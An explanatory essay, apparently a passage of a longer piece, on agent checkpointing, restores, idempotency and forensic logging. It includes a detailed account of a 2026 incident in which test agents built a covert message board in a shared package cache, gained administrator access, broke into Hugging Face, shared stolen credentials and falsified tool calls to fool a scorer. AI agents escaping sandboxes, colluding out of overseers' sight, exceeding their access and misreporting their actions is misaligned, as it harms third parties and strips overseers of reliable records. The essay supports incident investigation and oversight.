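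Wu, Li and colleagues searched all their executions for references of this kind and found 1,357. The most frequent were "now" (222 times), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83). "Earlier", "previous run", "this task" and "here" were also common. They recommend replacing such words with exact times, names and version numbers, but didn't test how many failures this would prevent.

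It is best to record exact times when the text first enters the context. For example, a harness could add the date and time to each tool result and ask for exact times in summaries. If a snapshot already contains "now", rewriting the sentence at the restore could invalidate the encrypted reasoning that follows it. The harness can instead append a message with the times of the save and the restore.

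### Why the order of acting and saving doesn't help

Choosing when to save can't guarantee that the agent's record matches the outside world, because an outside action and its record are on separate systems and one always happens before the other. Suppose that at step 48 the agent pays a $40 invoice for the shop's security certificate. If the harness pays first, a crash before the save leaves no record of the payment, and the restored agent may pay again. If the harness first saves "invoice paid", a crash before the payment leaves the invoice unpaid, and the shop may lose its certificate.

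Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed cloud resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. After the restore, the agent repeated or skipped the action in 90 of the workflows when it acted first, and in 93 when it saved first. Every interruption came at the worst time, so these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen.

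The harness can do better by saving twice, writing "about to pay invoice 17" before the payment and "paid" after it. A crash in between leaves only the first entry, so the operator can see that the outcome is unknown. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a system that stops in this situation and waits for an operator. If the operator reruns the unresolved calls, the number of repeated effects can't exceed the number of calls in progress at the time of the crash.

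*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that an agent can't always avoid paying twice by checking with the bank before it pays again. Suppose a payment request times out because the network has either lost it or delayed it. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent sees a timeout and no payment in the account, just as it would if the request were lost. If the request is lost, an agent that always completes its task has to pay again within some time T. It will do the same if the request is only delayed. When the delay is longer than T plus the time a payment takes to appear in the account, the shop pays twice.

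The argument doesn't apply if the agent knows the longest possible delay, because it can wait that long and then check. In Li's tests with six simulated services, waiting 120 seconds was enough in 99% of runs when every delayed request took 90 seconds. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an agent that waited up to an hour got only 84% of runs right.

Frontier models were good at checking whether the service had already acted. When it had and only its reply was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. But checking couldn't help when the request was still on its way, and they repeated the action in 56% of those runs. The agents usually didn't notice the duplicate, since they reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained one.

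### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that a client sends with a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. The harness can therefore resend a payment with the same key until it gets a reply, without risking a second payment if an earlier request arrives late. In Li's tests, adding support for these keys to every service lowered the share of runs with a duplicate from 28% to 4%. No duplicate occurred in the 432 cases where an agent reused the original key after a delayed request.

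A restore can defeat a service's check for duplicate requests, because the restored agent may not have the original key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent that made up its own reference number for each transfer at a simulated bank. When the agent returned to a checkpoint from before a completed transfer, it repeated the transfer under a new number in all 10 trials. It never did so in 10 trials without a restore. The bank's check for duplicates worked correctly, but it could not recognize the second transfer as a repeat because the number was different.

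In a 17-case pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, one small model also tended to generate a new identifier when it rewrote its code, and the identifiers didn't detectably reduce harm. It is therefore safer for the harness to create the key, save it before sending the request, and attach it to every later attempt.

A harness could also compute the key from the request's contents, so identical payments always get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov found that, in their recorded runs, this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared requests. But in 30 runs, it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after the agent had emptied it. Similarly, two $40 payments to the same company may be a mistake, or they may be for two certificates that the shop bought.

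### Records that stay when the agent goes back

If the company restores the web-shop agent to step 40, a key that the harness created at step 48 disappears from the agent's state. The harness must therefore keep its list of what the agent has already done outside the recovery boundary, even though the rest of its records are inside. When Zhang's *Agent libOS* restores an agent, it keeps the history of external effects instead of rolling it back.

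The harness also has to know which new request corresponds to which old one. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent buying one laptop for a school. The school approves the purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to one supplier, then goes back to a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier. If the harness considers only the restored state, it may ask for a second approval or pay both suppliers. In their design, a record that the agent can't change links both approval requests to the same purchase, so the second request reuses the existing approval. The earlier payment also stays on record, so the harness can refuse a second payment. They prove that a list of all calls and authorizations isn't enough without these links, because two histories with the same list can require opposite decisions.

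Zheng, Song and colleagues assume that the harness supplies the links by registering each possible call in advance, which suits a fixed purchasing procedure better than an agent that writes its own commands. *ACRFence* proposes having a small language model compare each new request with the recorded ones. The harness returns the old reply if the new request means the same thing as a recorded one, and otherwise blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng, Yang and colleagues haven't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a request.

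Transactions avoid the problem where the services support them, though ordinary email does not. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent's progress and the shop's orders are in the same database, the harness can save both in one transaction, and a crash leaves either both or neither. Across two systems, a two-phase commit does something similar. Each system first confirms that it can make its change, and they make the changes only after both have confirmed.

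Other effects can be reversed by a second action. Planarian, the save-and-rollback system by Guo and colleagues, records such compensating actions for remote services. When an agent changes rows in a supported database, Planarian stores the old values in the same transaction, and a rollback writes them back. This keeps a local report consistent with the remote records it describes. But a compensating action doesn't erase what happened in the meantime. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was short of the money until the refund arrived.

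The company can't undo an email that the administrator has read, so it can only keep a record of the email and add that record to the restored agent's context. This deliberately breaks the rule for consistent cuts, because the context then reflects an event that comes after the rest of the snapshot. The break is harmless as long as the record makes clear that the agent sent the email before the restore.

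*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses the same technique to let agents keep what they learned from a failed attempt, and points out that this information may no longer be valid after the restore. For example, when the files return to step 40, "The migration script deletes customer addresses" is still true, but "I have already backed up the addresses" may be false if the backup was one of those files.

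## What omissions hide from human overseers

Missing state can mislead the people who investigate an agent as well as the agent itself. After an agent does harm, investigators need to find out whether the cause was a user's request, a stranger's text, a faulty tool or the model's training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists causes of this kind and the records needed to test for each. Without the right record, investigators can reach a false explanation that fits all the evidence they have.

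The table gives an invented case from the web shop for each part of the state.

| Missing part | What happened | False account without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context from before compaction | A web page told the agent to email the administrator | The user asked for the email |
| Messages from the harness | The agent asked the owner a question, and the harness told it to continue | The agent didn't bother to wait for an answer |
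| Hidden reasoning | The agent reasoned that the accounts used the discount table, then deleted it anyway | The agent deleted the table by mistake |
| Memory store | The agent followed a note from an earlier session and skipped the payment test | Skipping the test was the model's own idea |
| Files in the sandbox | The agent ran a cleanup script that someone had altered to delete orders | The agent ran a harmless script, so something else deleted the orders |
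| Running processes | A job that the agent started at step 15 overwrote the prices at step 44 | The command at step 44 overwrote the prices |
| Weights | Training had rewarded the model for getting around blocked tools | Something in today's task prompted the workaround |
| Name of the model that answered | A fallback model wrote the command | The usual model wrote it |
| Sampling settings | The agent skips the test in one run out of ten at temperature 1 | The agent never skips it, because it didn't in reruns at a low temperature |
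| Permissions and approvals | The owner approved an update to the live shop | The agent updated the shop without permission |
| Outside world | Another agent asked for a password in a shared folder | The agent went looking for passwords unprompted |

In most of these cases, finding the missing record answers the question. For example, if the harness kept the owner's approval, the company knows the agent had permission. The memory store and the weights are harder cases, because an investigator can have a full copy of either and still not know where the behavior came from.

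### Who wrote the note?

Suppose the owner tells the agent, "The payment test fails on the old server, so skip it until we change servers on Friday." The agent saves this as "Skip the payment test". Three weeks later, the harness loads the note at the start of a new session, the agent switches the test off, and a bug charges customers twice.

The company's explanation depends on how far back its records go:

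1. In the chat log of the new session, nobody mentions the payment test. The agent seems to have switched it off on its own initiative.
2. The memory store contains the note, so the agent was following an instruction. But the note has no author or time limit, and the owner may get the blame for an order she never gave.
3. The store's version history identifies the session that wrote the note.
4. The log of that session contains the owner's message. The agent lost the time limit when it shortened the message.

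If the company stopped at the first account, it might replace the model, but the new model would read the same note. The full history suggests a different remedy, changing how the agent writes notes.

The store may also contain a note that never entered the agent's context that day, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that it influenced the agent. The investigator therefore needs a record of what the agent read. A restore trial can then measure how much the note mattered, though it can't identify who wrote it.

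### What did training contribute?

When a habit comes from training, there is no note to find. Every run of a model uses the same weights, so comparing those runs can't isolate the weights' effect. If the agent still skips the test in 12% of runs without the note, the cause could be its training or anything else the runs have in common, such as the system prompt.

The investigator needs a second set of weights for comparison, such as a copy from earlier in training. If the earlier copy skips the test in only 2% of runs from the same snapshot, the training in between raised the rate. But that training may have included thousands of tasks, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

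Even a developer with full access can struggle to find the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively explained that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

### Messages in a package cache

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, each in its own sandbox. But they all installed software through the same server, Artifactory, which keeps a cache of packages, and they left messages for one another in that cache. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the practice back to the spring:

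- **May 8:** During a training run, an agent couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. While trying to reach them through the package server, it happened to leave a file there.
- **May 12:** Another agent in training lacked a protein database and left a note asking others to upload it.
- **May 13:** More agents found such notes and added their own. They could do so with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages.
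- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet, partly with information from this message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board.
- **June 26:** Agents gained administrator access to the server during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.
- **June 27:** After a security alert, responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
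- **July 4 to 6:** The agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage for investigators, and started a new server.
- **July 7 and 8:** OpenAI resumed the tests, and within about a day the agents had a new board. This time they wrote their messages in the names of folders.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19 and 20:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the break-in.

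METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's account. It is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 took part in the attack.

An agent's actions often originated in another agent's run. On July 9, the agent that had started the main board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others whether anyone had credentials. The next day, another agent found working credentials on the internet and posted them. A snapshot of a third agent's sandbox might contain the Hugging Face credentials but not the request that led to them. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating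 agent.

An agent's own transcript was also missing some of what had influenced it. Containers sometimes reset during the tests, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier point and erased the recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. METR describes an agent that found messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. This mismatch occurs when a restore covers the agent but not its memory store, which here was the board.

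Agents also used the board to pass information from one to the next. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer took over the research. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain administrator access. Those agents didn't need to know about the earlier attack from training, because the information was in the cache.

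### Did the behavior survive in the weights?

The new server on July 6 had an empty cache, yet the agents soon had another message board. One explanation is that the habit of using one was in the model's weights. OpenAI states that it trained the research model behind the new board while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. This model was only for internal use, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it.

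OpenAI's review of its training runs supports this explanation. In rare cases, agents learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training then reinforced the behavior. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The empty cache also makes it unlikely that the July agents read the old messages. METR found that the agent that started the main board didn't know about another board that agents had started on the new server about five hours earlier. Other agents immediately understood the terse first messages on the main board. METR suggests that the agents shared an implicit context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

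However, the agents' situation could also explain much of this. They still shared a package server, and many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 were never solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents' activity in the cache. A model with different training might have had the same idea.

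OpenAI believes the habit generalized from training in which agents had an official collaboration tool and did better by working together. If so, the research model might have started a board in July even if no agent had left a note in May.

The chronology therefore suggests that a tendency to seek out other agents persisted through the weights. It doesn't show that exposure to the old board created the tendency, and there is no sign that the model had memorized the board's contents.

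A direct test would run the model and an earlier copy of it with the same tasks and an empty cache, and compare how often each starts a board. This would take a lot of runs if few agents ever take the first step. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 does. With 20,000 agents running at once, the chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

but in a test with 100 separate agents it is only about 1%. A reviewer could restore a single agent a hundred times, find nothing, and still see a board appear in the full experiment.

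The harness also affects how agents behave. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, agents' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. A tendency in the weights that is common in one setting can therefore be almost invisible in another.

### What the investigators had

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

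OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check by OpenAI suggested that these contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set came from a broader search for agents that had used the main board. From this set, the investigators learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their tool calls.

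To estimate how complete the final set of transcripts was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that wrote them. It found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for another six. METR concludes that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The 95% interval for the share of messages traceable to an exact action is about 86% to 97%.

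Three kinds of information were missing:

- **Lost activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's run, and some ended early. METR estimates that container resets erased 3 to 4% of what these agents did after they found the board.
- **Times of actions.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for single actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, such as when it ran a command that prints the date. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions to check the method.
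- **Other channels.** Agents also exchanged information elsewhere on the package server, on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of their communication through the package server.

The missing times make it harder to establish causes. Suppose one agent posts a password at 9:41 and another uses it at 9:43. The second agent probably got it from the first, but if either time could be off by five minutes, the second may have found it independently. The investigator can still settle the order if the second agent's transcript includes the post, unless a reset has erased that part.

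### Records that the agents could change

Agents had also altered some of the transcripts that the investigators had to rely on. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript doesn't match what the agent's command did. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out. In the cases it found, the agents reasoned about fooling an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and not about fooling people.

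OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two reports refer to different logs. Neither report explains the difference, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. METR's finding is the safer guide for planning an investigation because it comes from the transcripts that the investigators used.

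According to METR, the falsification didn't let agents read any output that was absent from the transcript. So the transcript was still a good record of what the model had read, which is what a restore requires. An investigator also needs to know what happened in the sandbox, and the transcript was no longer a good record of that.

Any record an agent can write to therefore needs an independent copy, made at the same time by a system the agent can't access. For the web-shop agent, the server that runs the model can log the model's inputs and outputs, the host machine can log which programs ran and which files changed, and the mail provider has its own list of sent messages. If the transcript contains "tests passed" but the host has no record of any tests, the investigator knows one of the two records is wrong.

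The copy also has to be safe from later edits. A common method is to chain the entries of a log together with hashes:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it, so anyone who kept the latest hash elsewhere can detect the edit. The chain doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when the system wrote it, so the log has to be produced outside the agent's reach.

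The system that keeps the copy needs its own credentials. On July 19, agents obtained many credentials, including those of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI copied the message board the next day, after agents had taken control of the machines that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, because it saw them try to edit or delete messages but didn't see them succeed. Regular copies to a separate system would have removed any doubt about whether the board had been altered.

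The names on the board didn't prove who wrote a message, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent posted as another by accident. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published signing keys. METR identified authors by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

### Are transcripts enough in practice?

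The transcripts had gaps, but the investigators could still use them to answer many of their questions. The raw reasoning showed that agents recognized the attack as outside their task and joined because they expected it to help the group. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found only three to six that briefly considered it. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

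In a simpler case, a transcript may be nearly all an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues discuss a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. A log of the email, the model's reasoning and its output would cover most of the information they ask for, but not documentation of Copilot's defenses.

An investigator can't tell from a set of transcripts alone whether the set is complete. METR could estimate what it lacked because the board was a second record of the same events. Without the board, the first 285 transcripts might have seemed complete. Most outside investigators would also have less evidence, because providers normally encrypt the reasoning they return.

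Even a complete set of transcripts may be too long for people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

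GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie. Investigators could check such an analysis against an independent log of commands and messages, if one were kept, without rereading every transcript.

### Cost, privacy and secrets

Saving everything an agent does could take a lot of storage, mostly for sandboxes rather than text. If each of 1,300 transcripts has 5 million tokens, together they take up 26 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Saving 8 gigabytes of working memory from each of 1,300 sandboxes just once takes about 10 terabytes. A company can therefore keep all the text and save whole sandboxes only at selected moments, especially since most turns change nothing that a restore needs.

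The more serious objection is that complete records contain private data. The web-shop agent's sandbox may hold customers' addresses, and the memory of its running programs may hold passwords. In the Hugging Face incident, agents posted stolen, working credentials to the board, so a complete copy of the board contained those credentials too.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. Incident reports would include redacted logs, and investigators could request the full ones. Some customers have agreements that the provider will store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a thorough investigation impossible, and they propose strict limits on who can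 get such an agreement.

Redaction can change how a restored agent behaves. If someone replaces a password in a snapshot with "[removed]", the restored agent will fail to log in where the original succeeded. Instead of redacting the password, the operator can revoke it and restore the agent with a dummy service that still accepts it. This keeps the agent's input exactly the same and makes the password useless to anyone who steals the snapshot. It doesn't work for a customer's address or medical history, which nobody can revoke.

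Investigators can read such data on site. METR and Redwood Research read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. This protects secrets, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgment about material they can't see. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

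Privacy is a weaker objection to keeping full records of internal tests, which often involve no customer data. OpenAI reports that the July incident didn't affect any customer data. OpenAI could have recorded its test agents much more fully than a company could record an assistant that reads its customers' mail.

### From a complete state to an explanation

Even a complete record would leave some questions open, because a state that is enough to predict an agent's behavior doesn't explain it. In the July investigation, for example, agents worried that the scorer would read their commands and results, but seemed to think it wouldn't read their reasoning. METR had the raw reasoning and still couldn't tell why. Training may have taught the model not to worry about scorers reading its reasoning, or the agents may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

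A restore trial that starts just before an agent reads the paper could help decide between these explanations. If the agents make the same assumption whether or not they read the paper, the paper isn't the source.

METR had asked for this kind of access in July, before its investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the request. Most of what METR asked for went beyond what the investigators later got.

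| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |

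For a deeper investigation, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. That would address the question left open by comparing the model with an earlier copy of its weights, but each version of the data requires more training. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Some experiments would need far fewer runs than the one about starting a board. Of the 533 agents that were well established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. To test this, an investigator could restore an agent from just before it reads about the attack and give it either the original board or a version with the same information but no requests.

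If 45 of 50 agents join with the original board and only 20 of 50 join with the other board, the requests clearly matter. If about 45 join with either board, the information alone is probably enough to make them join. The agents would have to work against a copy of Hugging Face's systems on a sealed network, and the results could be misleading if the agents notice it is a copy.

Nobody outside OpenAI can currently run this experiment, and perhaps nobody inside can either. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it. That is a reasonable precaution, since the model's agents had broken out of their sandboxes. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programs in which investigators work with a model on the developer's premises, which would allow some experiments without releasing the weights.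 For this experiment, though, OpenAI would have to keep the harness, the message board and the package server as they were in July, as well as the weights.
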